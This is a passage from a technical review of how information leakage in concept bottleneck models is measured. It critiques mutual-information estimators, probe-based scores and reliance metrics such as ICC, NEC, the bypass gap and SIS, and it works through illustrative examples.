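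The same kind of plateau appears in tests on other data whose true mutual information is known. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, tested InfoNCE, which trains a network to distinguish true pairs of values from mismatched ones. With 10,000 examples, its average error was 1.14 nats with 16 hidden units and 1.07 with 128 (a nat is 1.44 bits). A capacity sweep would have looked almost flat even though the estimates were off by more than a nat on average. Much of this error comes from datasets with very high mutual information, so its size is a poor guide to the error in leakage estimates.

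### Training length, sample size and refitting

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train each OIS probe for 25 passes over its training data, in batches of 128. In the hand-made test, each probe has 2,400 training examples and so gets 475 weight updates. TabularToy has 1,000 test examples, of which 800 train the probe, so each probe gets only 175 updates. A lower OIS on a smaller dataset may therefore only reflect less probe training. Training each probe until its loss on separate validation examples stops falling would remove this dependence and also stop the probe before it overfits.

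An undertrained probe makes a leaking model look purer, because almost any probe reaches the correct AUC from a binary concept, but detecting fine differences in a score is much harder. In the hand-made test, better probes would have raised the OIS of the impure scores and barely changed the OIS of the pure scores.

The results also vary from one fit to the next. Over five repetitions of the hand-made test, the reported spread in OIS was ±2.34 percentage points for the impure scores and ±0.43 for the pure ones. The larger spread would be consistent with some probes finding part of the pattern by chance while others missed it. However, each repetition also used newly generated data, so the spread reflects variation in both the data and probe training. Refitting the probes on the same split isolates the randomness of training, and redrawing the split adds the effect of which examples are held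 out.

Averaging over refits reduces noise, but the AUC is still too low if most fits miss the leak. The alternative is to keep the fit that does best on validation examples and measure its AUC on test examples. Picking the best fit on the test examples would bias the AUC upwards.

### Counting neighbours

Estimating mutual information directly avoids training a probe. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, introduced the nearest-neighbour method that Parisini and colleagues use for CTL and ICL, with *k* = 3 neighbours. For *N* examples of two variables, it works as follows:

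1. Treat each example as a point, with one variable as the horizontal coordinate and the other as the vertical. Define the distance between two points as the larger of their horizontal and vertical distances.
2. For each point, find the distance *d* to its *k*-th nearest neighbour.
3. Count the other points whose horizontal distance is less than *d*, at any height. This is *n*ₓ. Count those whose vertical distance is less than *d* in the same way to get *n*ᵧ.
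4. Calculate ψ(*k*) + ψ(*N*) − ψ(*n*ₓ + 1) − ψ(*n*ᵧ + 1) for each point, and average over all points.

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats. Some values needed below are ψ(1) = −0.577, ψ(3) = 0.923 and ψ(1,000) = 6.907.

The formula compares the number of points near an example with the number expected if the variables were unrelated. Suppose there are 1,000 points, and for one of them *n*ₓ and *n*ᵧ are both 50. If the variables were unrelated, the square where the two strips cross would contain about 50 × 50/1,000 = 2.5 points. The square extends to the point's third-nearest neighbour, so it contains about as many points as expected, and the point contributes −0.01 nats. If both counts were 10, the expected number would be only 0.1, and the point would contribute 3.13 nats.

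This method suits leakage measurement for two reasons. The squares are smaller where there are more points, so the resolution adapts to the data. Kraskov and colleagues also found that the estimate averaged zero for independent variables in every case they tried, though they could not prove that it always does. A clean score should therefore get a value near zero, apart from random error.

For dependent variables, the main error comes from treating the density of points as constant inside each square. This error depends roughly on *k*/*N*, where *k* is the number of neighbours and *N* the number of points, so a small *k* lowers it, while a larger *k* reduces random variation. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a *k* of 2 to 4 for measuring information, but up to *N*/2 for testing whether two variables are independent. A study could reasonably use a large *k* to test whether a score leaks and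 a small *k* to measure how much.

In the tests by Foresti and colleagues, the average error grew with *k* for all six distributions. For correlated normal variables, it rose from 1.80 nats with one neighbour to 2.12 with three. When one variable was continuous and the other was a rounded, discrete copy of it, the error rose from 2.23 to 2.79 and was the largest of the six at every *k*. These averages include tests with large amounts of information, where a discrete variable needs thousands of values and few examples share one. Estimation should be much easier for a label with two or eight values.

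### Tied values

The method relies on continuous variables, but CTL and ICL subtract the information between true concepts, or between a concept and the label, and these are usually discrete. Suppose there are 1,000 images and two independent concepts, each present in half of them. About 250 images share each combination, so every point has many exact copies, and the distance to its third neighbour is 0. No point is closer than 0, so *n*ₓ and *n*ᵧ are both 0. The formula gives

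0.923 + 6.907 + 0.577 + 0.577 = 8.98 nats,

or 13 bits. The correct answer is 0, and two binary variables can never share more than 1 bit.

Kraskov and colleagues also give a second version, which includes points at exactly the neighbour's distance and subtracts a further 1/*k*. Each count is then 499, and the estimate is −7.1 bits. They warn that any neighbour-counting code will give wrong results when many points coincide, and advise adding random noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to the data. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper, also warns that duplicates push a nearest-neighbour entropy estimate to minus infinity and can bias this estimate of mutual information.

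The noise works because it turns each group of identical points into a tiny cloud. Neighbours then come from the same cloud, and comparing the square with the two strips recovers the correct ratio of group sizes on average. But when both variables are binary, the noise adds random error for no benefit, because one can calculate their mutual information from a table of four counts.

These errors might not be visible in a published score. In a hard CBM, the predicted and true concepts are both binary, so their estimates are wrong by similar amounts and the difference stays near zero. With soft scores, only the true concepts have ties. An error of +13 bits in their estimate would make every CTL zero after clipping, while an error of −7 bits would push most values above 1. The CTL values reported earlier fit neither pattern, so the code behind them presumably handles ties somehow. Parisini and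 colleagues have published their code, and anyone comparing their scores with those from another implementation should check that both use the same rule for ties.

When a continuous score is paired with a discrete label, the method can work without added noise. Images with the same label have a vertical distance of 0, so the neighbours are the images of that label with the most similar scores. But this depends on how the labels are coded. CUB's 200 species have no natural order, and numbering them from 1 to 200 creates one. Kraskov and colleagues suggest first rescaling both variables to the same variance, which would place consecutive species only 0.017 standard deviations apart. An image's nearest neighbours could then easily belong to the species numbered just before or after its own, and renumbering the species would change the leakage score. Allowing only images with the same label as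 neighbours avoids this problem, as does using a method designed for mixed data, like the one in *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables* (2019).

### An entropy that can be negative

ICL divides by the entropies of the predicted concepts. Entropy is never negative for a score with finitely many values. The usual substitute for a continuous score is differential entropy, h = −∫ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*) d*s*, where *p*(*s*) is the score's probability density. A score spread evenly over an interval of width *w* has a differential entropy of log₂ *w*, which is 0 when *w* = 1 and negative when *w* < 1.

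A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its differential entropy can't be positive. If one of the two scores is spread evenly over that range, the normaliser in ICL is √0 and the ratio is undefined. If both entropies are negative, their product is positive and the formula returns a number, but it can't be read as a proportion. The pure hand-made scores have a differential entropy of −3.3 bits. Squeezing them into narrower intervals would make this more negative and the normaliser larger, so ICL would fall even though the scores shared the same amount of information.

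Differential entropy also depends on units. Writing a probability as a percentage adds log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits to the entropy but does not change mutual information. Two labs could therefore get different ICL values from the same model if one stored a score as 0.96 and the other as 96.

Sorting the scores into bins gives ordinary entropies, but the result depends on the number of bins. An evenly spread score has 4.3 bits of entropy with 20 bins and 8.3 bits with 320. A simpler solution is to report the shared information in bits, or to divide it by the entropies of the true concepts, which are discrete and the same for every model. CTL doesn't have this problem on a classification task because it divides by the label's entropy.

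### Smoothing away a small leak

The smooth estimate in Moreau and colleagues' training penalty comes from a different method. For each example, they compare the density of scores around *ĉ* among images of the same class with the density among all images:

Î(*ĉ*;*Y*) = average of log [*p̂*(*ĉ*|*y*) / *p̂*(*ĉ*)].

They estimate each density with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on the score of every example except the one being evaluated and averages the curves. The width of the curves follows a standard rule, σ = 1.06 × (standard deviation of the scores) × *N*^(−1/5).

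This width limits how small a difference the estimator can detect. In Case A, the first score takes the values 0.01, 0.04, 0.96 and 0.99, with a standard deviation of 0.475. With 1,000 examples, σ is 0.127, about four times the gap between 0.01 and 0.04. The curves around those two values overlap almost completely, so the estimated label information would be close to the true concept's 0.311 bits instead of the score's 0.811, and CTL would be near 0 instead of 0.62. σ shrinks so slowly with more data that reducing it to 0.01 would take over 300 million examples.

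Converted to logits, the same scores become −4.6, −3.2, 3.2 and 4.6. The gap is then 1.4 and σ is about 1.05, so the estimator could detect some of the leak, although the true mutual information is identical in both cases. The nearest-neighbour method has a milder form of this problem. Kraskov and colleagues found that it failed on one very skewed distribution and gave excellent results after they took logarithms. Researchers who find more leakage in logits than in probabilities could therefore convert one model's scores from one form to the other and estimate again, since any change must come from the estimator.

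Moreau and colleagues train their models on continuous concept annotations, so their scores need not cluster near 0 and 1, and the smoothing probably hides less. The bigger concern is that the penalty can remove only the label information that the estimator detects. An encoder could keep finer differences, and evaluating with the same estimator would miss them too. A probe or a nearest-neighbour estimate would be a more independent test.

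One of their results suggests that leakage estimates can also be too high. For AG News, a dataset of news texts in four categories, they report a CTL of 0.922 for the independently trained CBM built on the larger network, compared with 0.028 for the same design on the smaller one. The label has about 2 bits of entropy, so a typical score would have to carry at least 1.8 bits about it. Two such scores would then share at least 1.6 bits, yet the reported ICL is only 0.004. The encoder also had no label loss to encourage such a leak. An estimation failure or a misprint seems more likely than a real leak of that size, although the paper's averages rank the model last on CTL for this dataset.

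Both methods are less reliable when there are few images per class. CUB's standard test set has 5,794 photographs, about 29 per species, so each photograph has only about 28 others of its species to be compared with. Using the third-nearest neighbour therefore means averaging over about a tenth of that species' photographs. The kernel method estimates each species' density from only 28 curves, and random gaps in that density lower its average logarithm, which tends to make the estimated information too low. Moreau and colleagues' experiments use 15 species, which still gives about 29 test photographs per species, but the smaller total makes σ almost a third of the scores' standard deviation.

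### Why vectors and single numbers cannot share a baseline

Errors grow quickly when a representation has many dimensions. Suppose 1,000 points are spread evenly over a range of 1 in each dimension. With one dimension, an interval that contains three points has a width of about 0.003. With 16 dimensions, a cube that contains three points has a side of about 0.003^(1/16) = 0.70, which is 70% of the range in every dimension. The nearest neighbours are then far away, and treating the density as constant within the cube blurs most of the structure.

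Real vectors usually vary in fewer directions than they have entries, which makes the problem less severe. But the estimate for a vector still tends to have a much larger error than the estimate for a single number, and subtracting one from the other leaves most of that error in the result. Suppose a CEM's vector carries 0.8 bits about the label but the estimate is 0.4, and its binary concept carries 0.5. The estimated excess is then −0.1 bits, and clipping turns a real excess of 0.3 bits into 0. This is a good reason for Parisini and colleagues to drop the subtraction for CEMs, although without it, zero no longer marks a concept with no leakage.

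One way to keep a baseline is to shuffle the concept's vectors among the images in which the concept is present, and separately among those in which it is absent. This preserves the vectors' number of entries, their distribution and how well they predict their own concept, but removes any other link to the label. Subtracting the shuffled vectors' estimated information from the original vectors' compares two representations of the same size, so much of the estimator's error should cancel.

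This baseline also works for single numbers, and it detects the leak in Case B, where the encoder outputs *r* instead of *c* and the label excess is zero. Shuffling within each concept value removes all of the score's information about the label, so the difference equals the whole leak, 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

### Which general limits apply to a discrete label

McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can guarantee a large lower bound on mutual information from limited data without assumptions about the distribution. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states this result explicitly. If a method's bound from *n* samples is valid with probability at least 1 − δ, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ that bound is no larger than ln *n*. Doubling the guaranteed information therefore requires squaring the number of samples.

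This limit hardly matters for leakage about a discrete label, because a score cannot carry more information about the label than the label's entropy. The entropy is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label, 3 bits for the eight dSprites labels and 7.6 bits for CUB's 200 species, while ln *n* is 10 bits for 1,000 samples and 12.5 bits for CUB's 5,794 test photographs. The limit can matter for ICL and input excess, where continuous scores may share any amount of information with each other or with the image.

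*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) discusses four situations that challenge estimators: high mutual information, many dimensions, long-tailed distributions, and sparse interactions, in which only a few of many entries are related. A discrete label rules out only high mutual information. Logits can have long tails, and CEM vectors have many entries, with a leak possibly confined to one or two of them. The nearest-neighbour method uses the largest difference across all entries as the distance, so irrelevant entries would mostly determine which points count as neighbours.

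No estimator was best in every test by Foresti and colleagues. Nearest-neighbour methods beat classifier-like ones in low dimensions, which favours them for single concept scores. In higher dimensions, the classifier-like methods were more robust, and they stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples when there was little information to measure. Leakage from a vector about a label with a few values fits this high-dimensional, low-information case quite well.

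A score can also encode a discrete label in arbitrarily small differences. If the code were in the tenth decimal place, no probe or estimator with a few thousand examples would detect it unless someone had designed it to check that digit. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a code, though, because the label predictor would have to learn it too.

### What a study should report

A capacity sweep should vary the number of hidden units and include longer training and at least one other kind of probe. A tree-based probe is a natural choice, since Makonnen and colleagues found XGBoost the most reliable of three classifiers. For a nearest-neighbour estimate, the equivalent is to vary *k* and the number of examples, and to repeat the calculation on probabilities and logits. If the ranking of two models changes anywhere in the sweep, the study has no clear result about which one leaks more.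 If only the values change, the ranking may still hold, but the values depend on the probe as much as on the model.

Fits should be repeated at three levels, with results reported separately for each: new probes on the same split, new splits for the same model, and new models trained from different random starts. For a nearest-neighbour estimate, which involves no training, the error from a limited test set appears only when the split changes, for instance when the estimate is recomputed on random halves of the data.

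The shuffled baseline should keep each representation's link to its own concept and go through the same calculation as the real scores. Shuffling 20 times gives a range of values for a model with the same concept errors but no other information in its individual scores. For OIS, this range would include the effects of the concept errors and noise that raise a hard CBM's score, so only the part of a score above the range would suggest leakage. For CTL and ICL, the range would show how much of a small positive value comes from clipping.

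Planting a leak of known size measures how sensitive the whole procedure is. One can take a trained model's real scores, give each image a random bit, and shift one concept's logit slightly when the bit is 1, keeping the score on the same side of 0.5 so that concept accuracy does not change. One then uses a probe or estimator to recover the bit, and reports the smallest shift at which this succeeds and the share of the bit's information recovered. For CTL and OIS, the planted bit should be the label or another concept, since neither metric would detect an unrelated bit.

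The same bit is worth planting in more than one form. Most probes can easily detect a simple shift, but a pattern of narrow bands is hard to detect, and any metric that examines one score at a time will miss a bit split between two scores, as in Case C.

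## Measuring whether predictions rely on the leaked information

The metrics so far measure what representations encode, but a model may not use all of it to predict the label. The metrics also need concept annotations as a reference, which many recent CBMs lack. In these CBMs, a language model proposes concept names for each class, and a vision-language model such as CLIP scores how well each name matches a photograph, without anyone annotating the photographs. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* that this makes leakage hard to quantify with metrics designed for annotated concepts.

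The alternative is to start from the label predictor, which is linear in most of these models, so one can split each prediction into contributions from individual concepts. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) calculates a concept's contribution to a class as its score times its weight for that class. Suppose a photograph has scores of 2.0 for "black plumage", 1.0 for "large size" and 0.5 for "sandy beach", and the weights for "raven" are 1.5, 1.0 and 2.0. The contributions are then 3.0, 1.0 and 1.0, and their sum plus a constant is the logit for "raven".

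### Contributions from irrelevant concepts

*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) defines leakage as a decision that relevant information does not support. Its metric, Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC), measures how much irrelevant concepts contribute to the decision. To illustrate, suppose someone lists the relevant concepts for each class and then calculates the irrelevant concepts' share of the total absolute contribution. If "sandy beach" is irrelevant to ravens, the share in the example is 1.0/5.0 = 20%.

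A share like this depends on where each score's zero is set. If the average beach score is 0.4, subtracting 0.4 from every beach score and adjusting the constants to compensate would leave every prediction unchanged, but the beach contribution would fall from 1.0 to 0.2 and its share from 20% to about 5%. Srivastava and colleagues standardise all scores before fitting the label predictor, which at least sets the zero the same way for every concept.

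The choice of relevant concepts matters even more. A beach can be real evidence about a bird's species, so its contribution need not involve leakage. A relevant concept's score can also leak without raising ICC. In Case A, the first score encodes both concepts, and both are relevant to the label, so a label predictor that decodes the second concept from the first score still relies only on relevant concepts.

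Schoen and colleagues used ICC to compare bottleneck architectures, training strategies and decision processes. They found that a model can match state-of-the-art accuracy on common image datasets using only relevant concepts that count as evidence for the predicted class. This makes explanations easier to read because they consist of reasons a person would accept. The result is weaker evidence that leakage has gone, since the scores of relevant concepts could now contain the information that irrelevant ones used to carry.

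Schoen and colleagues, who presented ICC in October 2025, call it the first metric that directly quantifies leakage in CBMs, but other leakage metrics came earlier. OIS and NIS date from 2023, and six months before ICC, Makonnen and colleagues published their estimate of conditional leakage and Parisini and colleagues published CTL and ICL. The claim is more defensible if "directly" means measured in the decision itself, but, as Srivastava and colleagues describe, Ao Sun and colleagues had already assessed leakage in 2024 by removing the concepts that contribute most and measuring how quickly performance falls.

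Before ICC, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (April 2025) had already measured leakage in models built with vision-language models. It tested several of them on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with human-annotated attributes. It compared classifiers trained on predicted concepts with classifiers trained on true ones, and found leakage of 41% for an ordinary CBM, 42% for LaBo, which scores concepts with CLIP, and 92% for VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to label them. The ordinary CBM's leakage came mostly from a few concepts, such as "big lips" and "bald", while LaBo's was spread thinly over all of them. The test requires true concept labels, which CelebA has.

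### Replacing concepts with random ones

If a model's accuracy depends on what its concepts mean, it should fall when someone replaces them with meaningless ones. This test needs no annotations, and many CBMs fail it.

Srivastava and colleagues proved why. Their theorem concerns a CBM in which a pretrained network, the backbone, turns each image into *d* features *z*, and a linear layer turns those into *k* concept scores. They fill that layer with random numbers and consider how well a linear label predictor on the scores can imitate a linear classifier, with weights *w*, on the features themselves. The expected squared error is at most

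λ_max · (1 − *k*/*d*) · ‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and 0 if *k* ≥ *d*,

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction.

With two features, the random scores might be *s*₁ = *z*₁ + *z*₂ and *s*₂ = *z*₁ − *z*₂. The label predictor can recover *z*₁ as (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 and *z*₂ as (*s*₁ − *s*₂)/2, so it can do anything a classifier on the original features could. When there are fewer scores than features, the scores preserve only *k* of the *d* directions. On average, those directions contain a share *k*/*d* of the squared length of *w*, and the bound comes from the remaining 1 − *k*/*d*.

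Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this the linearity problem. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, whatever the scores between them are called. They trained linear CBMs on ImageNet100, a dataset of photographs of 100 kinds of object. Accuracy was over 85% both with random strings such as "yeoxs" as concepts and with terms from Roman law, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the backbone's features. They used 2,500 random strings and the ResNet-50 backbone has 2,048 features, so given the theorem, we would expect little loss in accuracy.

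Tapli and colleagues address this by making the concept encoder non-linear, with two layers and a ReLU between them. With this encoder, accuracy on ImageNet100 was 85.5% with relevant concepts and fell by roughly 25 points when they replaced those concepts with random strings. They conclude that the non-linear layer forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The drop does show that the choice of concepts now matters, but accuracy with random strings must still have been about 60%, when guessing would give 1%.

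That 60% does not measure how much of the original model's accuracy comes from leakage, because a model with relevant concepts may use different information from one with random strings, even if both have the same architecture. Tapli and colleagues say that their final model needs further testing for leakage. In one training step, the model's label predictor learns to imitate a linear classifier on the image features, which raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%. This step trains only the label predictor, so the improvement must come from better use of what the concept scores already encode, which could include leaked information.

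They also propose a metric for choosing concepts before training a CBM. For each image, they take the 100 concepts that match it best according to a vision-language model, convert the match scores to proportions that sum to 1, and compute the entropy in nats. A low value means a few concepts stand out. The maximum is ln 100 = 4.61. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. On CUB, the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31, not far below Roman law at 4.49. This metric can help reject an unsuitable concept set, but it cannot measure reliance, because there is no label predictor yet.

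### Limiting the number of concepts

The theorem suggests that random concepts work because there are so many of them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare CBMs at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the average number of non-zero weights per class in the label predictor:

NEC = (1/*C*) Σⱼ Σᵢ 1[*w*ⱼᵢ ≠ 0],

where *C* is the number of classes and *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight of concept *i* for class *j*. If three classes have 4, 5 and 6 non-zero weights, NEC is 5. To reach a target, they start with a strong training penalty that pushes most weights to zero, weaken it gradually until NEC is close to the target, then delete the smallest weights to match it exactly.

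The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random model has an untrained concept layer. LF-CBM trains its concept layer to match CLIP's scores, and ImageNet is the full 1,000-class dataset.

| Accuracy at NEC = 5 (%) | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP backbone | 67.6 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| ImageNet, CLIP backbone | 18.0 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CUB, CLIP backbone | 25.4 | 31.4 | 60.4 |
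| ImageNet, ResNet-50 backbone | 41.5 | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 backbone | 68.9 | 53.5 | 75.8 |

In most rows, the limit clearly separates random concepts from real ones. The exception is CUB with a ResNet-18 backbone, where random concepts beat LF-CBM by 15 points and come within 7 points of VLG-CBM. One probable reason is that the ResNet-18 commonly used for CUB has already learned to recognise these species, as Tapli and colleagues describe for their own experiments, so even random mixtures of its features contain useful species information. Training can also pick the best few of the 512 random scores for each species.

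Srivastava and colleagues also tested whether listing a model's top five concepts explains its decisions. On CUB, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions, 81% of LaBo's and 98% of those of LM4CV, a third model with CLIP-based concepts. These models rely on many concepts that a short explanation would omit. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, but they had trained it at an NEC of 5, so there was almost nothing to delete.

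NEC counts concepts but doesn't measure what each score contains, so it misses a severe leak that De Santis and colleagues found in VLG-CBM. They replaced the model's concepts for CUB with random phrases such as "bird pizza". Accuracy stayed close to the 76.7% of an unrestricted network, even when each prediction used only one or two concepts. VLG-CBM assigns concepts to classes before annotation, and its detector searches for a concept only in photographs of those classes. If "bird pizza" is assigned to one species, the detector can mark it as present only in photographs of that species, so an encoder that learns the concept learns to recognise the species.

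When De Santis and colleagues had the detector search every photograph for every concept, accuracy dropped for both real concepts and random phrases. Real concepts then gave slightly higher accuracy than random phrases when each prediction used few concepts. The original VLG-CBM's high accuracy at an NEC of 5 is therefore poor evidence that it uses its concepts as intended.

They measured sparsity with a variant of NEC, the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, NCC is the smallest number of concepts whose absolute contributions add up to at least a chosen share of the total, usually 95%, averaged over images and classes. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the first three add up to 9.6 out of 10, so NCC is 3 while NEC is 5. With three classes, an NEC of 5 limits the whole model to 15 concepts. NCC sets no such limit because a class can use different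 concepts in different images.

De Santis and colleagues' own model finds concepts inside a trained network and names them. On CUB, at an NCC of 3 to 5, the model was more accurate with its real concepts than with random phrases, but at an NCC of 10 or more its accuracy was similar with both. They conclude that limiting NCC reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. The limit can also remove legitimate evidence, since a species may have more than five useful field marks.

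### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues measured reliance differently in their October 2026 audit of CUB. Their bypass gap is a model's species accuracy minus the accuracy of a linear probe that receives only the model's concept scores. A large gap suggests that the model uses information other than those scores. The CEM described earlier has a gap of 15.3 points when trained on annotations of individual photographs and 7.2 points when trained on species-level annotations.

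The ordinary CBM had gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points, although its label predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues note that part of this may arise because the label predictor is trained jointly with the encoder, while the probe is trained afterwards. The 3.6-point gap is therefore a rough guide to the method's error, and it is half the CEM's gap on the same annotations. The 15.3-point gap is much stronger evidence of a bypass.

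A small gap does not rule out a bypass, because the gap compares accuracies instead of individual predictions. Suppose a CEM's concept probabilities identify the species, but its label predictor uses other information in the vectors instead. The probe would match the model's accuracy, so the gap would be zero. This is a realistic concern with species-level annotations, where a full set of correct concepts identifies the species.

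The audit also traced how species information gets into the scores, using the probe's species accuracy to measure how much they encode. Shrinking the patches of the 33-pixel encoder described earlier to 17 and then 9 pixels cut the probe's accuracy from 43% to 32% and then 16%. Some of this loss came from worse concept predictions, since concept accuracy fell from 90% to 84% and then 76%. Adding the label loss to the 33-pixel model instead put more species information into the scores, raising the probe's accuracy to 55%, but lowered concept accuracy to 71%.

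Blurring parts of the bird comes closer to a test of reliance, because it shows which evidence affects the prediction. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.76 on average and changed the predicted species in 49% of cases. Blurring another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.14 and changed the species in 14% of cases. The model relies mostly on the head, even though many of its concepts describe the wings, body or tail. Like the locality tests, this test misses leakage that comes from the correct part.

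### Side channels

Some concept models have a side channel, which passes extra information from the image to the label predictor alongside the named concepts. The unlabelled activations of a hybrid CBM are one example. Debot and Marra (2025) also count the vectors of a CEM as a side channel in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*.

Debot and Marra run each model in two modes. The default mode uses the side channel normally. The bottleneck mode replaces the side channel's content with something that does not depend on the image, such as its average over the training set, so only the concept predictions can distinguish one image from another. The sidechannel independence score (SIS) is the share of images for which both modes predict the same label. If the modes agree on 600 of 1,000 images, SIS is 60%. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence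 interval of 58% to 62% for this example, but the inequality they cite, 2e^(−2*n*ε²) = 0.05 with *n* = 1,000, gives ε = 0.043 and an interval of about 56% to 64%.

Models trained only for accuracy had a low SIS, even on MNIST-Addition. In this task, the label is the sum of two handwritten digits and the concepts are the digits, so a flexible label predictor does not need a side channel. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the two modes. With this penalty, models with flexible label predictors stopped relying on the side channel and stayed accurate. Models with simple label predictors could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because they could not compute the sum from the digits alone.

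On CelebA, the penalty only slightly reduced the accuracy of a model with a linear label predictor, from 84.94% to 84.75%. For the label "young", the largest weights moved from unnamed features to concepts such as "gray hair". Two existing methods for encouraging models to use their concepts improved SIS less than the penalty did. One of them randomly switches off the side channel during training.

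SIS can detect reliance on the side channel that a purely informational measure misses. Havasi and colleagues' completeness score estimates how much of the available information about the label the concepts contain. Suppose the concepts determine the label, the side channel also encodes it, and a linear label predictor puts all its weight on the side channel. The completeness score is 1 because the side channel adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts contain, but SIS would be low because the predictions depend entirely on the side channel.

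But SIS would be low in that example only if the labels are reasonably balanced. If 90% of images have the label "no", a model that relies entirely on its side channel might answer "no" to every image in bottleneck mode. The two modes would then agree on about 90% of images. Debot and Marra use a stricter version of the score for MNIST-Addition, partly because its labels are imbalanced. The replacement value could also distort the score. The label predictor may never have received anything like an average vector during training, and that alone could change some predictions.

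A replacement value is unnecessary if the label predictor only adds up its inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model in which every output token's logit is exactly the sum of three terms: one from known concepts, one from unknown concepts, which have no predefined meaning, and a residual. A known concept's contribution is its activation times the match between its vector and the token's output weights, summed over the tokens in a passage. If a logit of 8 consists of 5 from known concepts, 2 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual, then 3 of the 8 come from outside the known concepts.

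This sum attributes everything in a known concept's activation to that concept, including any leaked information. SIS has the same limitation, and Debot and Marra rounded their concept predictions to 0 or 1 to reduce such leakage. An ordinary soft CBM has no side channel, so its SIS is 100% however much its scores leak.

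## What leakage metrics are validated against

Nobody knows how much a trained model leaks, so researchers cannot check a leakage metric against a known true value on real data. Instead, they test whether the metric is zero for models that do not leak, rises when they deliberately add leakage, and predicts which models respond badly to interventions. Each test depends on assumptions about leakage, some of which researchers dispute.

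### Whether hard models leak

Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained hard CBMs as free of leakage by construction, so they count the high OIS and NIS of these models as evidence against both scores. Havasi and colleagues agree that hard CBMs avoid leakage, because only binary values reach the label predictor. But Makonnen and colleagues write that hard concepts also leak, though less than soft ones. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model designed to prevent this leakage.

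Sun and colleagues base their claim on the random-concept experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues described earlier. Accuracy from meaningless hard concepts rose from 55.8% with one concept to 78.3% with 100, and soft scores always gave higher accuracy. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reverses the finding and reports that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones.

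The accuracy of hard concepts is weak evidence of leakage, because most or all of it comes from the true concepts themselves. Mahinpei and colleagues measure leakage as the gap between the accuracy of soft and hard concepts, which makes the leakage of hard concepts zero by definition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo also make it zero by defining leakage as information in the soft scores that is absent from the hard ones.

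Rounded predictions can still leak, because an encoder's mistakes may depend on the rest of the image. Suppose half of all photographs show a bird over water and half show one over land, and the label is the background. The only concept is "striped wing", which is equally common on both backgrounds. The encoder is always right over land but predicts stripes for every bird over water. When a bird has no stripes, the prediction reveals the background, so conditional leakage is 0.5 bits. The label excess is 0.31 bits, which gives a CTL of 0.31.

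Whether the model uses this information depends on how its label predictor was trained. In independent training, the label predictor is trained only on true concepts, so it learns that stripes are uninformative and is right 50% of the time. In sequential training, it is trained on the encoder's outputs, so it can predict "water" whenever the encoder predicts stripes and "land" otherwise, which is right 75% of the time. Both models have the same encoder, so every metric of encoded information gives them the same value.

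High concept accuracy limits this kind of leak but doesn't rule it out. If a hard model is wrong about a concept 3% of the time, its prediction can carry at most 0.19 bits beyond the true value. Over CUB's 112 concepts, that could add up to 22 bits, and 7.6 bits are enough to identify the species. Real errors are unlikely to form such an efficient code, especially if the label never influenced the encoder.

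The dispute is therefore largely about encoded versus used information. Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning to exploit the encoder's mistakes, but those mistakes can still carry information about the label. A label predictor trained on true concepts can even benefit from them without having adapted to them. Suppose most birds of a species have striped wings, and the encoder predicts stripes for all of them, including a few annotated as having none. Its predictions then match the species better than the true concepts do.

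CTL and ICL measure encoded information, so a CTL of zero would be wrong in the water and land example even though the model is hard. The near-zero values that Parisini and colleagues found are plausible for their models, but clipping could have obscured a small leak, so the shuffled baseline described earlier gives a safer zero point.

Part of the disagreement arises because Sun and colleagues also count it as leakage when irrelevant concepts help to predict the label, even if the model predicts those concepts correctly. Their model allows a concept to contribute only to classes that a language model has listed it for. To train it, they annotate each image only with concepts listed for the image's class. De Santis and colleagues found that a similar practice let the phrase "bird pizza" identify a species. Sun and colleagues' method could therefore reduce leakage by their definition but increase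 the label excess.

### What a planted leak can establish

Planting a leak tests whether a metric can detect extra information in the form the experimenter chose. The test is useful mainly when the metric fails. For example, MIG completely missed the banded scores, so its value on a trained model cannot rule out that kind of leak.

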